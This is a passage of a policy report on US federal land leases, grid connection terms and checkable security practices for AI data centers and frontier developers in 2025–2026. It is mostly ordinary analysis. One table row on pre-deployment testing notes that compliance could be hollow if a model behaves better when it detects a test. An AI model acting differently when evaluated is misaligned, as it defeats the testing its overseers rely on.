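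On July 23, 2025, Trump revoked the order in a single sentence, with no reason given, of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025, Federal Register). In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House complained of "pages of DEI and climate requirements." The climate complaint is accurate, but the one about diversity, equity and inclusion is harder to match to the revoked order's text. That order set no diversity requirement of its own for lessees, though its labor criterion referred to an earlier Biden order on job standards.

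The White House did not mention model evaluations or security standards in the fact sheet. It may have disliked them, or it may have dropped them along with the rest of the order. The replacement order still offered federal land but did not require model evaluations.

### What the agencies had finished by July

The Department of Energy got furthest. On April 3, more than a month after Biden's deadline, it announced 16 possible sites (*DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, 2025). *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) asked companies what they would want from a site. The request kept Biden's target dates for construction and operation but cited Trump's own January order on AI as its policy basis, and it stated that the department was not yet inviting bids.

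The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands*, found the request largely consistent with Biden's order except that it dropped the clean-power requirement. The request was also much vaguer about security and safety. In discussing possible lease terms, Energy still proposed that developers bear all costs but no longer mentioned model evaluations or security standards. The request came more than three months before Biden's order was revoked.

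The Department of Energy chose four sites on July 24, the day after Trump revoked the order, according to Nuclear News' *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (2025). The trade site ExecutiveGov reported that the department expected to invite bids "in the coming months," so it is very unlikely to have signed a lease under Biden's program.

There is less evidence about the Defense Department. The Air Force had studied possible locations since early 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. It invited bids on October 15, and the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* attributes the effort to two Trump orders. There is no public sign that any part of the Defense Department chose sites or signed a lease under Biden's order.

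### Whether developers would have accepted the terms

No developer signed a lease, so nobody learned whether a frontier developer would accept government evaluations in exchange for land. Biden's schedule allowed about two years from the start of construction, at least as long as the largest private sites take, so the attraction of a federal site would have been earlier permits or an earlier grid connection. The order encouraged these but could not guarantee them.

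The evaluation term would probably have been a small burden on companies by comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed voluntary agreements in August 2024 to collaborate with the AI Safety Institute on testing their models. Another agreement would have changed little for them, though it could have mattered more for a developer without one. The lease would have made it harder for companies to stop cooperating, at least for models kept on the site.

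Clean power was a far larger expense, and including it in the same contract would have made the results hard to interpret. If every developer had refused to bid, the most likely reason would have been the power requirement or the schedule. If several had accepted, they might have wanted the land enough to sign almost anything, or found the safety terms too light to matter.

The combination also made the safety terms politically vulnerable, because Trump could remove them by revoking an order he criticized on other grounds. If the departments had signed leases by the summer, revoking the order alone would not have removed the duties in them, although the new administration could have declined to enforce those duties. The evaluation requirement never became more than an instruction to agencies. But the power to lease federal land did not depend on Biden's order, so a later administration could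 put a similar requirement in new leases without asking Congress.

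## Federal sites offered to data center developers since July 2025

By August 2026, a year after President Trump replaced Biden's order, the Department of Energy had picked partners for AI data centers at three of its nuclear sites. An investment firm, an engineering contractor and the Japanese investor SoftBank lead the projects, and none of them is a frontier developer.

### What Executive Order 14318 offers

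Trump's order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power plants, transmission lines, chip factories and other projects that supply them. According to the text in the Federal Register, a project qualifies for federal help if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Practically every data center project qualifies automatically, because the order defines one as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts.

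The order requires the Commerce Department to start a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. Much of this support would not trigger an environmental review, because agencies can skip the review if they lack substantial control over how a project uses the money, and they presume they lack it when they pay less than half of the project's cost. This gives agencies a reason to avoid detailed conditions, since using a loan to supervise a developer's model testing might count as substantial control and require a review.

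To speed up permits, the Environmental Protection Agency is to change rules that affect these projects and find contaminated land that developers could reuse. Officials are also to consult once on how common construction work over the next ten years would affect endangered species, which should shorten each project's review.

The order requires little of sponsors in return beyond their own investment. It does not require anyone to test models, protect model weights or delay a release. The Commerce Department advises on which sponsors get land, and the order neither requires nor forbids it to consider how a site's users handle their models.

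The order also opens military bases to data center developers, and the Air Force has sought bids for sites on some of its bases. The Secretary of Defense can lease spare land through a competitive process to support the military's energy, workforce and mission needs, as long as the project does not endanger the base. The military has good reason to demand strong site security from its tenants, but the needs listed in the order have no obvious connection to how a tenant's models behave.

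### Four sites and their solicitations

The Department of Energy considered all four of the sites it chose in July 2025 suitable for power plants as well as data centers. It invited bids that autumn, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) and POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*:

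| Site | Land | Original deadline for bids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho National Laboratory | About 44,000 acres | November 7, 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Two areas, about 245 acres | December 1, 2025 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Ten tracts, 3,103 acres | December 5, 2025 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Parts of a 3,556-acre site | January 30, 2026 |

The selected developers would have to build, run and later remove everything at their own expense, and arrange their own grid connections. Savannah River belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA (2025) promised to judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for obtaining permits. These criteria favor companies that can finish a large construction project, and they give a frontier developer no advantage for having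 excellent safeguards.

### What Oak Ridge bidders had to accept

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) lists five selection factors: the project description, the project plan, the return to the government, the bidder's organization and experience, and the bidder's finances. An online summary of the bid files for the department's *Request for Proposals* (2025) ranks the government's return and the bidder's finances highest.

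The security terms deal mainly with foreign influence. Bidders had to be American companies under majority American ownership and control, and could not be on any of several federal lists of restricted organizations. They had to disclose the foreign connections of everyone in the project and report changes within 15 business days for the life of the lease. The department could then require a person or company to leave the project. If that did not reduce the risk enough, it could terminate the lease, and the lessee could not appeal that decision. These conditions are clearer than any the government has published for the Gulf chip deals.

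The lessee would also have to meet the department's security requirements during construction, put up a fence if told to, and let officials enter at reasonable times. One area included the footprint of K-25, a demolished mile-long uranium plant that is now part of a national historical park. The department presumed that any data center there would have to convey the size of the old building. The terms on eligibility, security and land use contain nothing about testing models, releasing them or protecting their weights, though the department reserved the right to add requirements later.

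The department also kept control over subleases, which require its written approval and which it may refuse for any justifiable reason. If a builder wanted to sublet its finished data center to a frontier developer such as OpenAI, the department could refuse until OpenAI agreed to government testing. This would probably not work if OpenAI only bought computing capacity from the builder, because there would be no sublease to approve. The department seems uninterested in using its power this way, since the online summary lists no restrictions on future tenants except foreign ones.

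In return for accepting these terms, the lessee would get only the land as it stood, without utilities or any promise of a grid connection. The department's Loan Programs Office could lend large sums for the power plants, but in Idaho such a loan would not influence the lease, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The department therefore did not offer land and financing as a package, which might have persuaded bidders to accept more demanding terms.

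### The companies chosen in 2026

On July 20, 2026, NNSA chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River (NNSA 2026). Amentum's consortium plans a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, powered by natural gas at first and nuclear energy later. DC BLOX, which builds and runs data centers in the Southeast, will handle the digital infrastructure. Amentum and NNSA still have to agree on lease terms, and the project needs permits, safety and security evaluations, and other federal approvals. The safety evaluations almost certainly concern hazards at the site rather than AI models.

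The Paducah selection came nine days later. Brookfield, an investment firm, would lease the land and run a campus with 1.8 gigawatts of power, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The power company NextEra would build and own 2 gigawatts of gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The partners count these as 4.6 gigawatts of "dedicated generation," but batteries only store electricity, so the gas plants would produce slightly more than the campus could use.

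Brookfield and NextEra still have to negotiate the final documents, POWER reports, and Kentucky's utility regulator must approve the electricity supply agreement. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, but the partners say 2032. Brookfield put the total cost at $100 billion, 70% of which would go to servers, chips and other equipment, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026). It was still talking to companies that might use the data center. The department therefore chose the partners before anyone knew which AI developer would use the site, so it could not have compared developers' safety practices.

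The largest project is at a site outside the final four. In March 2026 the department announced a 10-gigawatt data center at Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio that had been among the 16 candidates. SoftBank's affiliate SB Energy would work with the utility AEP Ohio to build the power supply, including 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants. AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026) describes the project as part of a trade and investment agreement with Japan, which includes $33.3 billion in Japanese funding for the gas plants. The project is a direct form of industrial policy because it uses federal land to help secure foreign investment in American power plants.

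Portsmouth is also the only project with a known link to a frontier developer. OpenAI plans to lease an Ohio campus called PORTS-Pike, whose name suggests that it is part of the Portsmouth project. The department could have asked OpenAI to sign an agreement on testing or security as part of the deal, but the announced terms don't cover either.

The Department of Energy received proposals for Oak Ridge but turned them down for the time being. Spokesman Ben Williams said it would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* in late August 2026. Williams speaks for the office that cleans up old nuclear sites. Other parts of the department handle Idaho and Savannah River, so his statement is weak evidence about the plans there.

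### Whether federal land saves time

*The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* (Bazilian and Owens, 2026) argues that a federal site removes one bottleneck but leaves the harder ones: leasing, environmental review, power, grid connection, financing and construction. The early record mostly supports this. Thirteen months after it chose the four sites, the department was still working to complete its leases at Paducah and Portsmouth. If the department's schedule holds, Paducah will take about five years from selection to completion, compared with less than two years for the largest private sites. Portsmouth needs $4.2 billion in grid upgrades and new transmission lines.

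The Paducah partners reply that the old uranium plant left behind transmission capacity, water pipes, fiber and roads, which "significantly accelerates timelines to begin work," according to their statement in Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for the start of construction. However, NextEra still plans to upgrade the transmission lines, and the finish date suggests that the time saved is small compared with the time needed to build the power plants.

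A better argument for federal land is that it can avoid some local opposition. The two counties around Oak Ridge are imposing two-year moratoriums on data centers, according to Pounds, but these do not apply inside the city, where the federal tracts are. The tract next to the national laboratory is also exempt from local zoning. In Ohio, a group of residents filed a petition for a statewide constitutional ban on very large data centers days before the Portsmouth announcement. If such bans spread, developers will have fewer private sites, and the government can ask for more in exchange for federal land.

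Oak Ridge also shows that the government can have good alternatives to data centers. Companies on former federal land there have announced about $10 billion in investment, many of them in nuclear fuel and reactors, according to the Department of Energy's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State Launches Nation's Next American Energy* (2026). An agency with other prospective tenants can more easily turn down a data center developer that will not accept its terms. However, the department did not give this reason for turning down the Oak Ridge proposals, and Williams mentioned only the need to focus its resources elsewhere.

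### Commercial AI beside nuclear facilities

Savannah River is still part of the nuclear weapons program. NNSA is building a plutonium processing plant there and wants to finish it by fiscal year 2035, according to its *Update on the Savannah River Site Management and Operating Contract* (2026). It is therefore fair to ask whether a commercial data center belongs there.

The most developed treatment of the question concerns research partnerships between AI companies and the national laboratories. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes benefits for defense. Companies could train and test models on computers designed for national security work, and Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers. Being close to nuclear work might also deter thieves, because a foreign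 government that broke in to steal a model would risk the United States mistaking the theft for spying on its nuclear weapons and retaliating harshly.

But the same confusion makes a crisis more dangerous if the thief is not deterred. Partnerships also give hackers more ways in, because data moves among companies and laboratories whose security varies. CSIS warns that an intruder looking for commercial AI secrets could come across nuclear-related information on a laboratory's less restricted surrounding networks, even though the classified weapons systems are on closed networks.

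These arguments apply less strongly to a tenant that only leases land. A data center with its own building and network need not share data with the laboratory next door, and the Oak Ridge tract beside the laboratory lies outside the fenced area. The deterrent effect would also be weaker, since breaking into a tenant's separate network looks less like nuclear espionage. The physical risk remains, because construction brings thousands of workers close to sensitive facilities, and a foreign government that sabotaged the data center might appear to be attacking the weapons complex. That risk is greatest at Savannah River and much smaller at Paducah, where uranium enrichment ended in 2013.

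If a tenant did want to work with the laboratory, the government could offer it access to the laboratories' decades of scientific data and to simulations, such as those of nuclear reactions, that companies can't reproduce. CSIS recommends that companies pass a rigorous approval process before getting access to this data through a planned shared platform, the American Science Cloud. A frontier developer that dislikes the terms of a land lease can look for a private site, but it would have no comparable substitute for much of the laboratories' data.

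## Conditions on electricity and grid connection

A developer that leases federal land still has to arrange its own power. In 2026 the White House, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the governor of Texas each set terms for data centers that wanted more electricity. They asked companies to pay for power plants and transmission lines, to use less electricity when the grid is short of power, and to report how much electricity and water they would need. None of the terms covered how a developer tests its models or protects their weights.

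### From request to connection

Suppose an operator wants 300 MW for a data center in the region run by the grid operator PJM. It applies to the utility that owns the local transmission lines, which studies whether they can carry the load. PJM then runs its own studies. If the utility already takes transmission service from PJM, it notifies PJM of the extra load. If it needs new service, its request joins a queue that also includes power plants, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Requests in the queue go through up to three rounds of study, which estimate what new equipment the grid needs, what it will cost and when it will be ready.

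PJM's customer is usually the utility, which buys transmission service on the data center's behalf. A frontier developer that rents the data center is therefore three contracts away from PJM, because the developer has a contract with the operator, the operator with the utility, and the utility with PJM. Any obligation that PJM placed on its customer would have to pass through all three contracts to reach the developer.

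Who pays for grid upgrades depends on how the request for power is handled. A customer in PJM's queue pays for all the upgrades needed only because of its request. But if a utility adds lines through its own local planning, every customer in its zone shares the cost. Buckeye, an electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in Dominion's part of Virginia, driven largely by data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Because households may end up paying part of such bills, most of the conditions on power are financial.

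FERC oversees the transmission studies, while states set the terms on which a data center buys its power. K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026) describes the model terms that Pennsylvania's utility commission recently issued. Customers of 50 MW or more would sign contracts lasting at least five years after an initial period of growing demand, and would owe minimum charges even if they left early. They would also pay for any grid upgrade needed only because of them, even if others benefit from it. The model is largely advisory, and utilities can adapt it.

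### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, but Anthropic did not. The companies promised to "build, bring or buy" enough new generation for their data centers and to pay for the power lines and other equipment the centers need. According to TechInformed, they also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, to pay those rates whether or not they used the electricity, and to make backup generators available in emergencies. The American Public Power Association notes that the generation may be "new or otherwise additive," which leaves room for argument about what counts.

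POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* calls the agreement non-regulatory. No known license, permit or lease depends on signing it, so the government has nothing specific to take away from a company that breaks its promise. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) that the companies were making themselves accountable to the president and the American people. That accountability amounts to political pressure, which can be strong but doesn't let households sue if their bills rise.

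Even supporters interpret the pledge differently. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance praised it for letting companies decide whether to invest in generation, pay for grid upgrades or negotiate rates with utilities. If those are alternatives, the pledge is much weaker than a promise to do all three. A state commission could settle the question for a particular data center by approving a contract with minimum charges, as in Pennsylvania's model, but the company's obligation would then come from the contract rather than the pledge.

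It is hard to identify anything companies did differently because of the pledge. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, made the most specific commitment, saying xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main source for its supercomputer. But companies facing long waits for grid connections were already building their own power plants.

The dispute over costs also continued. PJM's last capacity auction, in which it pays power plants to be available, came up about 6.8 gigawatts short, and PJM planned a special purchase to fill the gap. *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, from the trade newsletter The Energy News Beat, reports that the original plan would in practice have spread the cost, up to $1.38 billion a year by its estimate, across all customers in each zone. In September FERC suspended the plan for five months, largely over who would pay, and the Energy Department filed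 a statement insisting that large users must fund the power they need. The department's filing suggests that the pledge had not settled the question.

### Faster connection for users that can switch off

The federal government has more to offer through the rules for connecting to the grid. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider whether large users that agree to cut their consumption should get through connection studies faster, perhaps within 60 days. According to FERC, he also asked whether they should pay the full cost of upgrades. His proposal generally covered users above 20 MW.

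FERC responded on June 18, 2026, by ordering six regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones, rather than writing a national rule. It provisionally found that PJM's rules appeared unjust and unreasonable because they were unclear about how PJM and the utilities would study large loads. In *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), the law firm Willkie compares this method with earlier cases in which FERC obtained acceptable terms from one company at a time and limited its exposure to litigation. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

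Consumer advocates from five states objected that the PJM order did not address how to divide the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). FERC did ask PJM for standard cost-recovery agreements and more public information about upgrade costs. Those measures would show who caused an expense and secure some payment for it, but they would not change the formulas that spread the remaining costs among customers.

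Faster connection in return for flexibility is already available in some places. The clearest example is the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central United States:

| Grid operator | What the user accepts or brings | What it gets | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPP | Interruptible service for up to seven years | Power before the upgrades for full service are finished | FERC approved it in June 2026 |
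| SPP | A new power plant close by that serves only this user | A faster study of the plant | FERC approved it in January 2026 |
| PJM | The ability to cut use within five minutes | An earlier connection | PJM proposed it in November 2026 |
| ISO New England | New power supply | Firm service, which is not interruptible in normal conditions | The operator has proposed it |

PJM also wants to study large users and power plants together in one 12-month process, which it says should be twice as fast as the current one. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that the first application window would open in late November 2027. A developer that needs power before 2029 would therefore gain little from this process. Howland's (2026) *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* reports that other operators focused on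 flexible use, rules for users that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs.

SPP would also cap what other customers pay for a new user's upgrades at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less, according to Holland & Knight. The $25 million limit applies to any user above 50 megawatts, so a 500-megawatt data center that needs $100 million of upgrades would have to pay $75 million itself.

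FERC does not accept every scheme that favors users with their own generation. Howland reports that, in addition to the jurisdictional problem, FERC found that the PJM plan it mostly rejected in October appeared discriminatory. Users in SPP's program choose interruptible service in exchange for an earlier connection, whereas PJM would have imposed cuts on users that had not brought new supply.

### The Texas pause and audit

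Texas has more freedom than most states to set terms for grid access, because FERC does not regulate wholesale power sales on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state utility commission to stop connecting new data centers until they had audited the projects in the queue. The audit covers each project's financing, tax breaks, owners, expected power and water use, and efforts to limit noise and other effects on neighbors, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT also postponed the first group study under its new connection process.

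The Texas grid connection queue held requests for 474 gigawatts from more than 1,800 projects, and data centers accounted for roughly 90% of that demand. The requests came to more than five times the state's record peak demand of 91 gigawatts (Casper 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*), though many of the projects will never be built.

The pause was narrower than these figures suggest. Jacobs' *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reported that it did not cover data centers outside ERCOT's area, such as those in El Paso, or projects that supply all their own power. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that the pause could delay about 300 large data centers. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the order "all hat and no cattle" and asked for laws instead.

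The audit nevertheless produced one of the clearest changes in company behavior of any condition on chips, land or power. Before the order, the utility commission had asked 377 data center companies about their water and power use, and only 28 answered. Abbott then threatened to deny grid access to projects that withheld the information (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). By early December, 95% of the projects in the audit had responded to a survey of more than 250 questions (KEDT, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*, 2026). The two surveys covered different groups, so the response rates are not strictly comparable, but the threat is the most likely reason for such a large difference.

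Companies were much less willing to answer when they lost nothing by refusing. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual energy and water use, noise levels and locations. By December 3, only six had said they were open to it. ERCOT offered to publish each project's county instead of its exact coordinates, but publication remained voluntary.

In September, Abbott also asked the state's environmental agency to stop issuing environmental permits for data centers, but in October two advocacy groups found that it was still issuing some construction permits. The agency resumed normal reviews in November, after ERCOT had gathered its information on community impacts, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. It then issued an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's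 *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

ERCOT had not finished the audit by December 3. It planned to finish by December 10 and discuss the findings with the utility commission a week later. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules. Companies that answered every question to regain their place in the queue may therefore have to wait again from January.

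### Why these conditions are easy to check

A utility can read a meter to see whether a data center cut its power use within five minutes. Under PJM's proposal, a customer's first failure to do so would suspend its service for 120 days and a second would end it, according to Holland & Knight. The penalty is more precise than any in the federal land leases or the Gulf chip deals. Regulators also don't need to know what a customer's chips are doing to check whether it has posted a deposit or paid for a transformer.

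Collecting data on energy use takes more effort but is still ordinary work for a regulator. In March 2026 the federal Energy Information Administration began voluntary surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington State and the area around northern Virginia. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) reports that, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the agency was moving toward a mandatory survey by April. The answers would include electricity consumption and some details of servers and cooling. An agency could use them to help estimate how much computing a site can do, but not to determine whether a developer tested a model trained there for dangerous abilities.

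### Whether a regulator could add AI safety terms

FERC probably could not require model testing under its present powers. It can regulate only what Congress has authorized, which for electricity means interstate transmission, wholesale sales and the practices that affect them. In its June order, FERC cited a Supreme Court decision that limits this last category to practices that directly affect wholesale rates. FERC could defend its authority over connection studies because they determine which upgrades go into transmission rates. A test of whether a model can help design a virus has no such link to the price of electricity.

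The Federal Power Act forbids "undue" discrimination among customers, but a grid operator may treat customers differently if they affect the grid differently. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission let the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator, require large users to undergo extra studies, send live data and allow remote disconnection because sudden changes in their demand can destabilize the network. But two 300 MW data centers with the same equipment and pattern of use put the same strain on the grid, even if only one hosts carefully tested models, so a grid operator would struggle to justify connecting that one sooner.

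Some security conditions are easier to defend legally. After an incident on July 22, 2026, PJM proposed rules for keeping large computing loads connected through grid disturbances. An intruder who could switch a gigawatt data center off and on might deliberately cause such a disturbance, so FERC could plausibly defend a requirement to secure the systems that control a site's power and cooling. The same reasoning would not cover model weights, because someone can copy them without affecting the grid.

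State regulators might have more freedom to set such conditions, depending on their laws. Utilities generally must serve customers in their territory on reasonable and equal terms, but a legislature can change that duty. Texas has already asked about matters beyond electricity, including water, noise and ownership, and regulators could use a similar audit to ask whether a site had passed an outside security inspection. Refusing power because a site had not passed would be harder to defend than refusing it because a company would not answer.

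Utility commissions also lack the expertise to judge model tests, since they mostly employ engineers, economists and lawyers who work on rates and reliability. They could accept a certificate from the Commerce Department instead, but would then have to decide what to do if it lapsed. Disconnecting a running data center would interrupt service to all its customers, including those unconnected to the model. A regulator that wanted to threaten to withhold power would do better to do so before the site opened.

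### The case for a fast track

Congress could avoid the problem of authority by creating a federal fast track for companies that meet security standards. Supporters could point out that the grid connection queue is already not strictly first come, first served, since FERC has approved quicker service for users that offer flexibility or build power plants. Protecting advanced models from theft also benefits the public. Companies that wait years for a connection would value the time saved, and the government could offer that reward without paying a subsidy.

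But flexibility helps other customers, and security does not. A data center that switches off during a shortage leaves more power for everyone else, and one that brings a new power plant adds to the supply. A data center with excellent guards and encrypted weights uses as much power as an insecure one, so moving it ahead in the queue would delay a factory, a housing development or a smaller AI company. It could also favor the largest developers, which could most easily afford to meet a demanding security standard, and equal-service rules exist partly to stop utilities from favoring their largest customers.

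The case for rewarding secure AI developers with faster grid connections depends on whether Congress considers model theft dangerous enough to justify making other customers wait. Even if it does, a federal fast track could speed up transmission studies, but not line construction or state decisions about siting and retail service.

A security standard would be easier to add to federal permitting. A program called FAST-41 gives selected infrastructure projects a coordinated timetable for their federal reviews, and in April 2026 it accepted its first data center, QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5. The agency that runs it does not sell electricity, so a utility's duty of equal service would not apply. Congress would probably have to add the standard to the program's entry criteria. The reward would be modest, since FAST-41 does not change environmental law or the grid queue, but admitting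 a secure project would take no power from anyone else.

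## Which developer practices can be checked

Meters make the conditions on electricity easy to check, but no meter shows whether a developer handles its models carefully. A government that wants to reward careful developers has to pick practices that an inspector can check. A practice makes a usable condition if it passes five tests:

- The government can define it in advance, so both sides know what counts as a breach.
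- An outsider can observe it without taking the company's word.
- Faking it costs nearly as much as doing it.
- It reduces a serious risk.
- Inspectors can check it without exposing secrets, such as a model's weights or the design of its defenses.

Few practices pass all five tests. Requiring two guards at every door, for example, is easy to define and observe but does little about most risks from AI. A requirement that the model be safe would cover nearly everything that matters, but nobody knows how to check whether a model meets it.

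Nine practices come up most often as possible conditions. Few have an official inspection schedule, so the inspection intervals given here are only plausible.

| Practice | What an inspector would see | How often | How compliance could be hollow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection of model weights at a stated level | Access logs, network design, results of attempted break-ins | Yearly, plus surprise tests | The company guards the main copy and overlooks others |
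| Staff vetting | Background checks, list of people who can reach the weights | At hiring, then yearly | The list omits contractors and administrators |
| Chip inventories and location checks | Serial numbers, counts on site, signal delays | Counts twice a year, signals daily | The chips stay put while a banned customer rents them remotely |
| Customer identity checks | A sample of customer files and ownership records | Quarterly | A shell company or reseller hides the real user |
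| Incident reporting | Reports, compared with system logs | Within days of each incident | The company defines "incident" narrowly or doesn't look |
| Testing before deployment | Results, and access to repeat some tests | Each release | The model behaves better when it detects a test |
| Outside audits | The auditor's report, including its limits | Yearly and after major changes | The company chooses and pays a lenient auditor |
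| Evaluators inside the company | Their findings and their account of what they couldn't see | Continuously | The company restricts their time, access or contacts |
| Safety case before a large training run | A written argument and the evidence behind it | Each run above a set size | The company argues only for claims that are easy to support |

### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for protecting model weights comes from the research organization RAND (2024), which interviewed about 30 security and AI experts. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins, and grouped the defenses into security levels (SLs) by the attackers they should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

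| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, an insider threat program |
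| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

At SL5, a developer would keep weights cut off from the outside world except as needed to serve customers. It would protect them as the government protects its most sensitive intelligence, and buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or make its own. It would also need eight independent layers of defense, up from four at SL4. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

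A government couldn't simply require "SL4" in a lease, because RAND describes its security levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and its experts agreed only about the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Requiring particular measures would be easier. BIS did this in the AI Diffusion Rule with FedRAMP High certification and limits on output speed, both of which resemble measures in SL4. But RAND's experts disagreed even about the output limits, which some considered very useful and cheap, and others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

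An inspector could also test a developer's security by hiring a team to try to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights. A successful theft would show that the security had failed, but an unsuccessful attempt would show only that the developer could stop that team, which is much easier than stopping a foreign intelligence service. Inspectors would also learn how the defenses work and become targets, which is a reason to use government staff with security clearances.

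No frontier developer appears to have shown independent inspectors that it meets all of SL4 or SL5, and some seem to have been far below those levels. In a talk titled *Security*, a leader of the Security Level 5 Task Force, which is writing a standard for SL5, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. That practice would fail SL2. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Developers may have improved since then without publishing details, and they have good reasons not to describe their defenses in public.

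### Standards still in draft

In December 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defense and resistance to AI-enabled attacks, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). NIST was still working on the draft in May 2026, according to the slides for its *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026). NIST intends the profile to help organizations measure their own practices and find gaps, so a government would have to set a passing grade before making it a condition of access to chips, power or land. The European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is also still a draft.

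Private groups have aimed higher. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes plans for a technical standard and a roadmap, with working groups on staff, supply chains, machines and networks. The first draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and special hardware. According to *Lisa Thiergart*, Foresight Institute's profile of the task force's senior director, the task force wants frontier developers to be protected by 2028 against attacks by states. Requiring Security Level 5 (SL5) before then would probably exclude every developer and therefore not change any developer's behavior.

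Securing the weights also leaves out much of what a rival would want to steal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five more levels for protecting the techniques that make models better. An employee can reveal some of these techniques in a short conversation. An inspector can look for extra copies of the weights but can't find out who remembers a training method.

### Staff, chips and their location

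RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger. Background checks are easy to verify, but a clean record at hiring is weak evidence of how someone will respond if a foreign agency offers them money years later. The number of people who can access the model weights is more informative, and an inspector can check it by comparing the official list of those people with the access logs. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut that number to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or infeasible.

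Chips are easier to inspect because they are physical objects with serial numbers. An inventory, like those BIS required of validated end users, shows where the chips were on the day it was taken. Location checks are meant to cover the time between inventories.

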